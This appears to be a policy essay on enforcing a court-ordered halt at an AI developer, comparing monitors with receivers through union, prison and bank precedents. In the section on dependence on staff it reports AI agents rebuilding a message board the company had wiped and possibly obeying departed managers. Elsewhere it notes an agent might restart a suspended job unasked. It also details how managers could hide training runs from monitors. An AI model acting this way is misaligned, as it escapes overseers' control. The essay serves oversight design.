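Stopping work at an AI developer is simpler than building a health service, which requires recruiting psychiatrists and waiting for a budget. A receiver could disconnect the research chips on the first day. The difficulty would be finding research that managers had hidden, and neither California case tests whether a receiver could do that.

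### The Teamsters and Local 560

American prosecutors have also used both methods on trade unions controlled by organised crime. Under RICO, the federal racketeering law, a court can put a union under a trustee. The Association for Union Democracy's *What to Know About Federal RICO Monitorship?* explains that filing or threatening a RICO suit can also get union officials to negotiate.

The first of these suits, in 1982, was against Local 560, a New Jersey branch of the Teamsters, the truck drivers' union. The Provenzano family, who had close ties to the Mafia, had run it for years through bribery and violence. A judge ruled for the government in 1984, but the trusteeship didn't begin until appeals ended in 1986. The trustee replaced the local's executive board and ran the union. In the first election under the trusteeship, in 1988, members chose the brother of a man the court had barred from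 running because of his links to the old leadership. The trusteeship ended in 1999, with the local free of Mafia control.

Prosecutors wanted something similar for the whole union. In June 1987 the Justice Department announced a plan to remove the Teamsters' 21-member executive board, according to Transport Topics' *Federal Teamsters Intervention Started 11 Years Ago*. It sued in 1988 but settled in March 1989, just before trial. The union kept its leaders and accepted three court-appointed officers. One investigated corruption, another could discipline officials and expel them from the union, and the third supervised elections. Starting in 1991, members voted directly for their top officers, whom convention delegates had previously chosen.

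The officers and their successors removed hundreds of people from the union. They also caught one of the new leaders, Ron Carey, a reformer who won in 1991. He was narrowly re-elected in 1996 after his campaign illegally used union money. The election officer overturned the result, and Carey was later expelled. Supervision didn't prevent the cheating, but a monitor with the power to void an election could undo the result.

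The Teamsters monitorship was also slow and expensive. The AFL-CIO, the main American federation of unions, complained after 13 years that its investigations were extremely costly. In June 2026, the Teamsters announced that they and federal prosecutors had asked the court to end the decree (Teamsters, 2026), and a judge agreed on 3 September. *U.S. District Court Grants End to 37-Year Federal Monitorship of Teamsters Union* (Deniz, 2026) presents the ruling as a complete end to monitoring. The union will now handle discipline itself but must keep direct elections. Experts quoted in Law360's *Election Reforms Key As Teamsters Monitorship Winds Down* credit those elections with keeping organised crime out.

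Local 560 spent 13 years under a trustee, while the national union spent 37 years under court supervision. Size may explain some of the difference, since the national union had well over a million members and hundreds of branches, while Local 560 had several thousand members and one office. The national officers could also expel people, a much stronger power than most corporate monitors have.

Other unions' results have varied. Jacobs and Stohner (2003), in *Ten Years Of Court-Supervised Reform*, count about 20 suits after Local 560's and closely study the one against the New York carpenters' union. They find both successes and failures there, and call for better records of such cases. The carpenters had accepted a court-appointed investigator in 1994, but in 2010 the union's leader pleaded guilty to racketeering after taking bribes from contractors.

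Direct elections gave Teamsters members a lasting way to remove bad leaders. A halted AI developer has no equivalent, because shareholders elect its directors, and the shareholders may want the research to resume more than the managers do.

### A monitor and full custody compared

For an AI developer, the two methods would differ less in what outsiders could find than in what they could do about it.

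| | Monitor | Full custody |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $62 million a year for the example team and its test computing | The same inspectors, plus new managers and any business lost under them |
| Intrusiveness | Sees research, chips and weights | Controls those, and also products, pay and contracts |
| Speed of detection | Days, with continuous meters and logs | Similar, though managers can't refuse an interview |
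| Power to act | Reports; can suspend jobs if the order grants stop authority | Can also dismiss people, change passwords and cancel contracts |
| Managers' incentives | They may gain from a secret model | The receiver gains nothing from one, but little from running the company well |
| Dependence on existing staff | Needs them to explain the systems | Needs them to explain and run the systems |
| Exposure to lawsuits | Disputes over access and fees | The same, plus owners' claims for lost value |
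| Risk that the state uses the models | Lower, because the company keeps the weights | Higher, because an official appointee holds them |

The last two rows have a precedent in Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies that the government put into conservatorship in September 2008 to rescue them. In 2012 the government changed the terms so that the Treasury took nearly all their profits. Shareholders sued, and a jury awarded them $612 million in 2023, more than a decade after the change.

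The government might be tempted to use a receivership to get an AI developer's models. Intelligence agencies might want an unreleased model that is unusually good at hacking, and a receiver could hand it over without the owners' consent. Under a monitor, the company would still hold the weights and could make the government go to court. If a judge did appoint a receiver, the order should prohibit the government from using the models beyond the access ordinary customers had on the day of the halt. It should also require the receiver to report every government request to the judge and the owners' lawyers.

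It is also easy to underestimate how much a receiver would depend on the company's staff. A receiver can quickly dismiss the chief executive but can't operate a hundred thousand chips without the engineers who set them up. If many of them resigned in protest, the receiver might struggle to keep the service running or the weights secure. The receiver would also inherit the company's AI agents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that during the 2026 break-in at OpenAI, the company wiped a message board its agents were using, and the agents built a new one within days after testing restarted. Agents may also keep following instructions from managers who have left.

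### The arguments for each

The main argument for custody is that it removes the people with a reason to cheat. A monitor has to catch every attempt, because those people need to succeed only once and can learn from each failure. Rikers supports this argument, since nine years of detailed reports and recommendations didn't make the city obey. Even the estimated 18% to 25% fall in violations at monitored companies would be far too small for a halt.

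However, Martin easily found out that the jails were violent but lacked the power to make the city change. At an AI developer, by contrast, research could be hard to find but easy to stop once found. A monitor with the authority to stop research already has a receiver's most useful power. A receiver would read the same logs and could be fooled by the same disguised jobs if the engineers who ran them stayed loyal to the old managers.

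A monitor leaves the owners in charge, so the government doesn't have to run the rest of the business or defend every product decision. A monitor is also easier to get, because owners may agree to one in a settlement, as the Teamsters did to avoid a trustee, but would fight a takeover for as long as they could.

That argument is weaker if the owners obey only while it suits them. The Teamsters' settlement survived a corrupt re-election campaign because the court's officers could order another vote, but no order can make a developer forget what it learned from a forbidden training run. Patience with a union or a jail causes real suffering, but the judge can still correct the problem the next year, whereas a judge enforcing a halt may get only one chance.

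A monitor with stop authority seems the better starting point, because most of the extra cost of custody would be wasted if the company was obeying. But a monitor would be a poor choice for a developer whose managers had been caught hiding research before the halt.

### A cooperative developer and a dishonest one

Suppose the managers intend to obey. In the second month, the monitor finds 2,000 chips running an unregistered job. An engineer had started a security test without filling in the registration form. The company explains this the same day and accepts a two-day suspension, which wastes $288,000 of computing (2,000 chips × 48 hours × $3 per chip-hour).

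A receiver would have reached the same result at a much higher cost. If the company takes in $40 billion a year and 5% of its customers leave because they don't trust a supplier under court control, it loses $2 billion a year, about 32 times the cost of the monitor.

Suppose the managers are hiding research on 5% of the chips by labelling it as customer traffic. On day 20, the monitor notices that the traffic doesn't match the customers' bills and suspends the job. On day 25, the same work reappears under another label. Meanwhile, an executive tells staff to send all the monitor's questions to the legal department, much as Richards's office tried to do at Rikers.

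By then the hidden chips could have performed about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which is below a limit of 10<sup>25</sup> but could be plenty for further training. The monitor can suspend the new job too, but the managers have now learned two ways of getting caught, and they still control the passwords to the weights. In an afternoon, a receiver could dismiss the executive, put someone else in charge of the job scheduler and withdraw the managers' access to the weights. The receiver couldn't undo the first 25 days but could find the results and have them deleted.

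At the start, the judge can't tell which of these companies is in court. Each breach should change the judge's estimate, though by different amounts. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the managers are hiding research. A dishonest company has a 50% chance of leaving an unexplained gap in its records in a given month, and an honest one has a 5% chance. After one such gap, the chance that the managers are hiding something is

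(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 53%.

The judge should order a closer look at that point, but there would still be almost an even chance that the managers were honest. Suppose the monitor then finds that someone has restarted a suspended job, which is 20 times as likely at a dishonest company as at an honest one. If the two events are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the managers are dishonest rises to about 96%. These percentages are guesses, but they show why a halt order should treat a restarted job far more seriously than a first gap in the logs.

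### Naming the breaches in advance

The order could therefore appoint a monitor first and list the breaches that would lead to a receiver. Banking law has a similar trigger. Since 1991, regulators have generally had 90 days to take over or close a bank once its tangible equity, roughly what its owners would have left if it paid its debts, falls to 2% of its assets. Congress wanted to stop regulators from leaving insolvent banks open in the hope that they would recover.

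That rule never applied to Silicon Valley Bank, because the bank's reported capital was far above 2% until the week it failed. A halt order that required proof of a finished model would have the same weakness, so its triggers should include conduct that usually comes earlier, such as tampering with a meter.

| Breach | Immediate response | Does it bring in a receiver? |
|---|---|---|
| A mislabelled job that the company reports within a day | The monitor checks it | No |
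| An unexplained gap in the records | The monitor suspends the affected chips | Only after a second gap within 90 days |
| Refusing access after the technical master has ruled | Daily fines | Yes, after 24 hours |
| Deliberately restarting a suspended job or altering a log or meter | The monitor disconnects the chips | Yes |
| Deliberately copying weights without approval | The monitor locks the machines involved | Yes |
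| A confirmed training run above the limit | The judge orders the results deleted | Yes |

Without the exemption for prompt reports, an honest manager who discovered a mistake might hide it for fear of losing the company. The word "deliberately" is needed because an AI agent could restart a job without anyone's permission. But it also lets managers blame an agent for a restart they requested, so the order could make the company prove that nobody told the agent to do it.

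The company could agree to these terms when it signs the settlement. Commercial lenders often include a clause that lets them ask for a receiver if the borrower defaults. Judges usually give such clauses considerable weight but still decide for themselves. A judge overseeing a halt would have the same discretion, but the company would have much less to argue about if it had already accepted that a particular breach justified a receiver.

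A judge could at first limit the receiver's powers to the weights, the chips and the research staff, leaving the owners to run sales and customer service. Swain's order for Rikers similarly covers only the areas where the city was in contempt. A limited receiver would cost less and disturb fewer customers than full custody. But the September dispute at Rikers shows the risk of shared control, so the judge's order for the developer should state that research and computing staff answer only to the receiver. If the owners interfered, the judge could extend the receiver's control to the whole company.

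The monitor shouldn't be the person who would become receiver. Someone who would get a larger job by reporting a breach has a reason to find one, and the company would point this out at hearings. The monitor's engineers would already know the systems, so they could still move to the receiver's team on the same pay, as the special master's experts did in California.

### Whether a court could act within days

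In the prison cases, appointing a receiver has been slow. At Rikers, more than two years passed between the request for a receiver in November 2023 and Deml's appointment. In that time, a developer hiding 5% of its computing power could use it to perform about 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 14 times the lower limit.

Much of that delay came after the judge had decided to appoint a receiver. Swain ordered the appointment on 13 May 2025 and wanted at least four candidates by 29 August. Applicants could email a cover letter, a résumé and three references, according to Amsterdam News' *Receivership search begins after federal judge greenlights takeover* (2025). Deml started five months after that deadline, and Law360 reported that his pay and staff were still unsettled when Swain appointed him. In the California case *Coleman, et al v. Schwarzenegger, et al* (2024), Mueller gave the two sides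 21 days to argue against starting formal proceedings for a temporary receiver. Peters took over almost 14 months later.

Courts can move much faster when they think money is about to disappear. In February 2009 the securities regulator asked a federal judge in Dallas to put a receiver in charge of Stanford Financial, which had sold investors about $7 billion of fraudulent certificates of deposit, and the judge did so the same day. The regulator had been investigating for years, so it already had plenty of evidence. Statutes let regulators put a bank into receivership just as quickly, and Silicon Valley Bank had a federal receiver on the day it closed.

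A halt is more like these cases than like a jail case, because weights can disappear faster than money. A judge could probably appoint a temporary receiver within two or three days if the order had already taken care of the steps that take longest. It would name the receiver and a deputy, in case one of them declined, and set their pay and powers. Both would already have security clearance and have visited the company's sites. The monitor's logs would supply the evidence.

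The application for a receiver would need to be secret, because a company with two days' warning could use its whole fleet to perform about 7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP before the receiver arrived. Federal rules let a judge issue a temporary restraining order without telling the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. The judge could use it to freeze the research chips and the weights, appoint the temporary receiver at the same time, and hear the company's side within those 14 days.

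The company would appeal, which federal law allows as soon as a judge appoints a receiver. The appeals court might pause the appointment while it considers the case, as an appeals court briefly did with Apple's monitor. The halt order should therefore keep the monitor's powers separate from the receiver's, so that if the receiver had to leave for a month, the monitor could still keep the suspended chips disconnected.

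Gaining control of the computers could take longer than getting the judge's signature. On the first day, the receiver would have to change the passwords for the weights, the job scheduler and the cloud accounts without cutting off customers. The receiver's team could rehearse this with the company's engineers twice a year, on a copy of the access system, and report to the judge how long each rehearsal took.
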